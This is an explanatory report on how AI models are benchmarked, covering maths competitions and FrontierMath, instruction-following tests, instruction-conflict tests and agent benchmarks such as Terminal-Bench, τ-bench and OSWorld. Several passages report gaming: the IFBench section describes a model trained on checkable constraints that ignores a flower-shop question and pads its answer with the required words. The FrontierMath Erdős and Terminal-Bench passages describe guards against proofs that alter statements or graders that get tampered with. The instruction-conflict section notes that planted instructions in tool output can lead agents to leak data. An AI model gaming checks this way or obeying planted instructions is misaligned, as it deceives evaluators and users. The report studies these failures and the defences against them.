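The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. The MathArena project tests models on this and other competitions soon after they take place, before the problems can enter training data. A program checks final answers. Judges award points for proofs criterion by criterion, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page, and for the 2025 olympiad the judges were human.

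*MathArena* (2025) covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. The best models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1% of human participants in final-answer contests, but no model reached 40% on the IMO proofs.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI did much better at the same olympiad with unreleased models. Both solved five of the six problems within the time limit and earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, according to Dawn (2025), and OpenAI announced its own score. Five human contestants had perfect scores. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that a year earlier Google's system had needed two to three days to solve four problems.

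The setup probably explains some of the difference from MathArena's results. According to Google's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the company gave its model high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints about IMO problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were less of a leap than they seemed, because public models already had much of the necessary ability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved a problem of medium difficulty when MathArena counted the best of four attempts.

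GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that anyone could use, scored a perfect 42 out of 42 on the July 2026 olympiad, and several groups reproduced this with different setups, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by a company that makes a coding agent. Cline's graders saw the marking scheme and reference solutions but not the name of the model behind each proof. A much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold. Several independent perfect scores are strong evidence that the olympiad no longer challenges the best models. DeepSeek's gold is less certain, because two stricter decisions about partial credit would have put it below the cutoff.

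### Proofs from current research

Olympiad organisers choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon. First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, instead uses problems from its contributors' own research. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to work on ten such problems without human help. The contributors had already solved each one in at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers then met for two days to grade the anonymised answers, using negative marks to discourage wrong ones.

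GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none.

The reviewers also judged citations and exposition, which Lean can't check. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and the exposition was weak even in ProofCouncil's answers, a third of which received negative average scores. But expert grades can leave the number of solved problems uncertain. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported the best result from the previous round as "six or seven" out of ten. In that round a referee could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, so the count depended partly on which flaws were acceptable.

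### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath uses answer matching again, but with much harder questions. Epoch AI recruited more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and IMO question writers, to write original, unpublished problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, none of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

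Every problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Other mathematicians review each problem for correctness, clarity and difficulty. They also look for shortcuts, since a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. A model can still calculate small cases, spot a formula and apply it without proving it.

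According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a Python function that has 30 seconds to produce the result. The model can use up to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes, on each problem, but it has to submit an answer after 660,000.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which led to a dispute over the score of its model o3.

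### What version 2 corrected

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI had reviewers recheck a random sample of its problems. They found errors in about 5%, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues described as comparable to that of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released version 2 on June 12, with fixes for errors in 42% of the problems.

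| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

The errors had made models look weaker than they were. Epoch AI puts the error rate of version 1 at 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, so a flawless mathematician would have scored only about 60%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%. If about 29 of the 48 were sound, the model had solved roughly half of the sound problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models available then. Some of the other problems were probably out of reach only because their reference answers were wrong.

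Scores on version 2 rose quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives these figures for Tier 4:

| Model family | Model | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| Claude | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| Claude | Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

OpenAI gives no figure for Google's Gemini models. The figure for Fable 5 matches the 88% from Epoch AI's own test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, so it did as well on the research-level problems in Tier 4 as on the rest. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4.

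Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for the test. Astra solved 40 of them (97.6%) and Fable 5.1 solved 36 (87.8%). If Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, the two models differed on four problems. One of two equally good models would solve all four such problems one time in eight, so the gap is only weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics. Epoch AI's combined mathematics index, on which Astra set a record of 170, draws on more tests.

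On September 12, three months after version 2 came out, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位.

### Questions nobody has answered

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate benchmark of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board rates their importance on four levels. For the lowest level, "moderately interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

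Epoch AI has no reference answers for these problems, so it chooses ones whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in one grid. Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier.

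Epoch AI runs new flagship models four times on each problem, with web search and tools for running code. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the group doesn't publish percentage scores because it retires each problem after an AI system solves it, since a later model's solution would not be a discovery. The group also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists.

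Verifiers can be faulty too. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have failed to recognise correct solutions. The format also favours combinatorics and number theory, where the answer is more often a concrete object. Most open problems require a general proof, so they don't fit the format.

It can also be hard to decide who solved a problem. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page records two cases from August 2026. Epoch AI credited humans with solving a group theory problem, because one of the researchers had said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. A day later, it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix that a team of three people and Claude had found. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

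### What a solved open problem shows

The best-known results of 2026 came from open problems rather than benchmarks. On May 20 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n.

On July 19 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of space to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the factor and finding two points that the map sends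 to the same place.

A score on a test with known answers can include memorised solutions, but no complete solution to either conjecture existed for a model to memorise. The results also matter to mathematicians, unlike answers to test questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had criticised the use of these problems to measure AI progress because many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he and Adamczewski call the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other famous problems a "watershed moment". Epoch AI noted in July 2026 that the most impressive AI results up to then had still applied known techniques and not required new theory.

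Announcements like these don't show how often a model succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They don't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much a skilled mathematician guided the search. People also choose the problems, and readers don't know how many others they tried first.

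Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to supply the missing numbers. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A submission could change a definition to make the statement trivial, or use a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unproved step. A separate program therefore checks that the statement is unchanged, allows only standard axioms and runs the whole proof through a clean copy of the kernel.

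GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. The Astra run nominally cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. In the same run, Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős raised in 1931 and that was probably his oldest open problem. The disproof didn't count towards the score because it cost $405.

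With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and two others in only one attempt out of three. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. An announcement of only the five solutions would have omitted the costs and the failed attempts.

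People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI released over 700 proofs from an internal model that month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many of the 17 solutions came from this collection. Future models may learn these proofs in training. Epoch AI can exclude the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, but that would leave only 51 for a model trained on all 17 solutions.

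## Tests of instruction following

Instruction following is the ability to do what someone has asked, in the form they asked for. A model can get the content of an answer right and still fail at this, for example by writing two pages when the user asked for three sentences. The instructions may be in the latest message, an earlier one, or the system prompt, a text that the operator (the company whose product uses the model) puts at the start of every conversation.

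### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only constraints a short program can check. It avoids instructions whose results readers may dispute, such as writing in a funny tone. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more of these constraints. In one, the model must use fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink.

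Such a program can reject a response that follows the instruction. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text keep it from matching. IFEval therefore has two scores. Strict scoring checks only the original response. Loose scoring also checks seven edited versions, which remove the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. But loose scoring can also accept a response that breaks the instruction, since one that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

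The score also depends on what the tester counts. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first measure and 76.9% on the second under strict scoring. The difference grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five in about 77% of its responses (0.95⁵). With ten constraints, the figure drops to about 60%.

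IFEval is now easy. Of the 64 models on the *IFEval* page of LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score, 95%.

### Constraints that models have not practised

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Developers often made training data for following such constraints, and the makers of Nemotron-4 340B took constraints from IFEval's own list. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 58 other types and 300 prompts based on unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Programs check the answers, as in IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

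The same paper's training experiments show how narrow the skill can be. Models did worse when the numbers in the constraints differed between training and test, for example when they trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and were tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a greater variety of constraints did improve performance on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model, Tülu 3, on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which are in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench.

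This training rewarded the model whenever a program confirmed that it had met the constraints, and the model's answers got worse in other ways. For example, one prompt included a question about a flower shop's profits and required certain words, several highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the required words in bold. GPT-4.1 rated how well the answers dealt with the requests, leaving the constraints aside, and gave the model lower scores after training than before. IFEval and IFBench cannot detect this reward hacking because their programs check only the constraints.

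IFBench scores do not closely track general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the benchmark, published results from Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4.20 led with 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that developers train heavily for coding and tool use, and instruction following rarely improves as a by-product.

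Ai2's article also said that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because of saturation. The top score has stopped rising. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, 0.4 points above the best result in May, and the margin of error on a test of this size is about four points in each direction. However, the 24-point gap between Grok and the best Claude model suggests that the test still separates leading models.

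### Instructions from earlier in a conversation

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep track of what a user has already said. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a request that the model must answer. In one, the organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. In another, a user choosing a restaurant mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy and then asks for dessert recipes. Other conversations require the model to return to an earlier version of a document, or to stand by its own advice when the user contradicts it.

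The researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of six models from 2024 failed. This made the benchmark hard, but also biased it against those six. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%.

By March 2026 the top score was 65.7%, and Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, asked whether 66% might be a soft ceiling. In late April, the leading models on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard were above that level, with Meta's Muse Spark at 75.5% (±4.1 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. The hardest category in March was returning to earlier versions of a document, where the best score was 57.5%, compared with 82% for remembering details such as an allergy.

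It is less clear whether length alone makes a conversation harder. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no trend between the number of turns and the score on MultiChallenge, but its conversations are fairly short, at about 1,200 words on average. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that the best model on an older benchmark, Multi-IF, fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that frontier models stayed below 60% on medical conversations averaging 22 rounds, though these may be difficult because of the medicine. Hy-MultiTurn's own benchmark covers lengths that MultiChallenge does not, using Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns with planted distractions.

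IFScale, a benchmark from the company Distyl AI, tests how well a model follows many instructions in a single message. The model must write a business report that includes every keyword on a list. Performance declined as the number of instructions grew, though the pattern of decline varied among the 20 models tested. The models were better at following earlier instructions.

### Rubrics written by experts

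A simple program can't check many instructions, such as a request for a formal tone. *AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,645 dialogues with prompts and rubrics written by people. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and the response passes only if it meets them all. In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%.

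The number of criteria differs among the three parts of the benchmark, which affects how to read GPT-5's scores:

| Where the instructions are | Criteria per dialogue | Responses meeting all criteria | Implied success per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Earlier turns | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| System prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

The last column estimates the success rate per criterion from each score, assuming that failures are independent and every dialogue has the average number of criteria. GPT-5 scores lowest on system prompts, but those dialogues also have the most criteria. It probably fails a larger share of the criteria for instructions from earlier turns.

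Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8% on AdvancedIF with thinking and 58.2% with minimal thinking. The MultiChallenge leaderboard shows the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 56.0% without thinking and 37.2% at the maximum setting. Scale Labs does not explain the drop. A fault in the setup, such as a length limit that cut answers short, seems at least as likely as a real loss of ability.

### Instructions that conflict

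Developers usually want a model to put the operator's system prompt above the user's requests, and the user's requests above any text that a tool returns, such as an email or web page. That text may contain planted instructions, and a model that obeys them could leak data or take actions the user never wanted. Businesses also rely on this ranking to enforce their rules, for instance when a customer asks a service agent for a refund that company policy forbids.

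*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests how models handle conflicting instructions, using 2,323 conflicts and 365 similar scenarios without a conflict. In one conflict, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". Programs check the responses where possible, and language models with rubrics judge the rest. Across 32 model configurations, overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user. Models that did well on one kind of conflict didn't always do well on the other, so a test that covers only conflicts between users and system prompts can overstate how safely an agent handles text from tools, such as emails. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped some models but not others.

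*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message over format, wording and style. A program can check which instruction a model followed in each conflict. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which message contained an instruction. On four conflicts examined more closely, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 13% of the time, but it is a small model and frontier models may behave differently.

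### How far to trust a model as grader

MultiChallenge compares two ways of grading with a language model. When the grader read the whole conversation along with general criteria for passing, it agreed with human raters only about 36% of the time. Agreement rose to about 93% when the grader saw only the final reply and a yes-or-no question written for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The experiment changed both the criteria and the amount of text the grader read, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered.

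The six models passed only about 23% of the conversations on average, so a grader that failed every response would have agreed with people about 77% of the time. The 36% and 93% agreement rates should be compared with that figure, not with the 50% expected from a coin toss. A grader with 36% agreement must have passed many bad replies. At 93%, the grader still made mistakes, but they mostly cancelled out, and each model's average score was within 1.6 points of the score from human graders.

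Small changes in wording also matter. In early 2026 Scale revised 54 of the 273 tasks, partly because some questions allowed more than one reasonable verdict, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro the grader. According to Gupta and Siegel, the grader's agreement with people rose by more than five points. Starting from the earlier figure of 93%, that rise would put agreement above 98%, so agreement had probably fallen on newer models' answers before the revision, or Scale measured it differently. Gupta and Siegel don't separate the effects of the new wording and the new grader, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

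Graders may also favour models from their own family. A Google model graded the March ranking and another Google model ranked first, although narrow yes-or-no questions leave little room for favouritism. As a precaution, one of the office-work tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides its rubric checks among graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Switching to a better grader can change some models' scores more than others. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three tests in August and updated a fourth, most models moved by less than a point on its index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The four tests made up 44% of the index under the weights published in June, so that gain corresponds to about six points on those tests.

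Comparing two answers adds another problem, because their order can affect the verdict. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used such comparisons to test a new training method meant to remedy the kind of training failure that produced the flower-shop answer. It counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, and 213 of the 1,500 comparisons were ties, so the order affected at most 14% of the verdicts. The new method won 1,065 comparisons and lost 222, too wide a margin for order effects to explain.

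Graders are least reliable when instructions conflict. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that most graders did significantly worse than random guessing on a set of test cases where the system prompt and the user conflicted. They tended to choose the answer that followed the user's instruction and broke the system prompt's rule. A rubric that states which requirement to check should reduce these errors, since the grader no longer has to determine which instruction takes priority.

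### Which tests are still in use

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models came with an IFEval score, and some developers still publish one. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses IFEval's strict and loose scoring and also requires answers to be coherent and in the right language.

Independent evaluators now give instruction-following tests less prominence. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench, with five attempts per prompt, but none of the nine tests in its November 2026 index specifically measures instruction following. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists no instruction-following benchmark in its chapter on technical performance, which covers topics from coding to robotics.

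Instruction following still affects the index through tests of professional work. One of the nine, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks based on long documents and 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of the task's criteria. At almost 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time would pass only about half of the tasks if its failures were independent. But a model can fail because it misread the document or because it ignored an instruction, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

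## Tests of multi-step tasks

Repairing a server or rebooking a flight may take a model hundreds of actions, whereas answering a question takes one. Each action changes what the model faces next. For example, a command may delete a file, a customer may change her mind, or a pop-up may cover the button the model was about to click. The grader usually inspects only the final state, not the steps the model took to reach it.

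### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing it is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance is about 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100. At 99.9% per step, the chance for 100 steps is about 90%, so an improvement that would barely show on single questions can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks.

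Real agents depart from this formula mainly because they can notice and correct mistakes. When a mistyped command returns an error message, the model reads it and tries again. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds on about 90% of 100-step tasks. Some mistakes can't be repaired, however, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Mistakes also tend to occur together, since an agent that misreads the instruction may get most later steps wrong. The same average error rate therefore causes fewer failed attempts than the formula predicts.

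### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI models complete tasks in a command line. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a container with the necessary files and software, a set of tests, and a reference solution. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews. An agent might train a first version, find that the file is too large, shrink it, and then have to recover the lost accuracy. Every test must pass, so a classifier that meets only one requirement receives no credit.

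Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in November 2025, 28 turned out to need repairs. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. Nine tasks depended on online resources that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions and the tests disagreed. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

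Version 2.1 fixed these faults in May 2026, but scores changed unevenly. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.9 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 points in Terminus 2.

The top scores on version 2.1 are now close together. On October 1, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27%. These percentages correspond to 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts, which would be three attempts at each task, so the models were probably one success apart.

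In July, the Terminal-Bench team replaced the benchmark's tasks with the 74 in version 3.0, which include formal proofs, mechanical designs and music scores. The agent and the grader run in separate containers, and only the finished files pass between them, which makes it harder to tamper with the tests. The new tasks also separated models better. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

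Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks and an eight-hour time limit for each. Of the eight tasks that the Terminal-Bench team dropped, two had become too easy, two had provoked refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or cases where a model exceeded its output limit, so some lost points have little to do with command-line skill. Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page with 64.8%, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 58.2% each.

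Testers now use the version number to determine what to redo. They rerun the models when the first number changes and regrade old attempts when the second changes, but a change in the third requires neither. Under this scheme, version 4.1 changed only the grading, and Opus 5.5's score moved by just one point, to 65.8%. Fable 5.2 has the same score, and an entry called Copilot Fusion is ahead of both at 71.2%.

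Terminal-Bench tasks may not resemble what people do in a terminal. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from 80,870 recordings of real terminal sessions and tested eight models on 200 of these tasks. The highest score was 62.5%, and scores correlated only weakly with those on Terminal-Bench (r = 0.20). The correlation is imprecise because it is based on so few models, but it gives little reason to assume that the Terminal-Bench leader is also best at everyday terminal work.

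### The τ-bench series

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer service, with one language model playing the customer and another acting as the agent. The customer model gets private instructions describing what the customer wants. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database that it cannot see directly. The test has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

Suppose a customer wants to move to an earlier flight, but the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. The agent asks for the booking number, looks up the ticket and finds that it is one of the cheapest. It should refuse, even if the customer insists. If a change were allowed, the agent would need to confirm the details and then call the tool that alters the booking. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the grader then checks whether the database exactly matches the one correct outcome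 and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.

In the original tasks, only the agent could use tools. τ²-bench added telephone support tasks in which the customer can use tools too, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent may have to talk the customer through a repair that it can't perform itself. Sierra, the company behind the series, builds customer-service agents. Its *τ³-Bench* added voice calls and tasks that require searching large collections of company documents, and corrected some of the older tasks.

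Sierra's *τ-voice* reports scores of about 85% for the best text models, naming Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from late 2025, and the test had already stopped distinguishing between their developers by then. Voice agents' scores rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The banking tasks, which depend on company documents, were much harder. Sierra reported about 63 points of headroom on them in an article on Opus 4.7, which implies a best score of roughly 37%. All these scores are for single attempts. Scores on pass^k, which requires success on all k attempts, would be lower.

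The database check is objective, but it can be too lenient. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing passes the check. The search for exact text can be too strict, as with IFEval.

The simulated customer is a more serious weakness. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had real people do all 165 original tasks and measured how their behaviour differed from that of the simulated customers. A τ-bench score is good evidence that an agent can follow a policy and use its tools correctly, but weaker evidence that it can deal with real customers.

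### OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset to a saved state. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the tester loads a saved state with certain programs and files already open, then gives the model an instruction. The model receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke, and receives the next screenshot. When the model finishes or runs out of steps, a script checks the result, for instance whether a file has the right contents.

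In 2024 people completed 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld and the best model completed 12.24%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025 with more than 300 bugs fixed, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's figures for this version from June 2026, reproduced in CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*, are 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Opus 4.8, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four are above the human figure, but people were tested on the original tasks, bugs included, and might well have scored higher on the corrected ones.

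*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks, mostly across several applications. They take agents more than 250 steps, while tasks in the earlier version took fewer than 30 on average. The median time for a person is about 1.6 hours. The best model in the first results completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents forgot constraints, missed information that appeared partway through a task, and didn't check their work.

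Opus 5 has since completed 44.3% of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI. An agent that had a 99% chance of getting each step right and never corrected a mistake would get through 250 steps only 8% of the time. To reach 44%, it would need to get 99.7% of its steps right. Opus 5 probably makes more mistakes than that and fixes many of them.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp tests how well models find facts that are hard to locate on the web. OpenAI released its 1,266 questions in April 2025. Each has a short answer but describes its subject indirectly, so one search is not enough. A question in this style might ask for the title of a thesis whose author later coached a certain rowing club and married a botanist. The model has to follow one clue to a list of candidates, use the other clues to eliminate most of them, and go back when a promising candidate fails, but the grader checks only the answer.

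In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% and Opus 5 scored 90.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 85.9% in February, according to gentic.news. With this many questions, the 95% margin of error for a score near 91% is about plus or minus 1.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's 0.7-point lead over Opus 5 is within that margin, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly behind both.

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns of leaks and overfitting because the questions and answers have also spread through papers, leaderboards and logs. A model that browses the live web could find a question's answer on a page about the benchmark. The web changes, so two models tested months apart don't search the same material. The paper's version replaces the live web with a fixed collection of tens of millions of Wikipedia documents, which makes runs repeatable but means models no longer have to deal with real websites.

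### Work that takes days or weeks

MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether a model can rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program but can't search the web. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs, including some the model has never seen, and the outputs must match exactly. This is an unusually objective way to grade weeks of work, because the original program provides every correct answer.

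One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Opus 4.7 also led the leaderboard in summer 2026 with a score of 56%, although every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to figures reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

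The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole score, but the screening doesn't show how much it contributed.

In Vending-Bench, created by the company Andon Labs, the model runs a simulated vending machine business, and there is no point at which the task counts as complete. The model researches products, emails suppliers, sets prices, pays daily fees and directs a second AI agent to do physical work such as stocking the machine, according to *Vending-Bench* (2025). Time moves forward with each action. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to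 take advantage of the model, and averages the results of five runs. The score is the amount of money the model has at the end.

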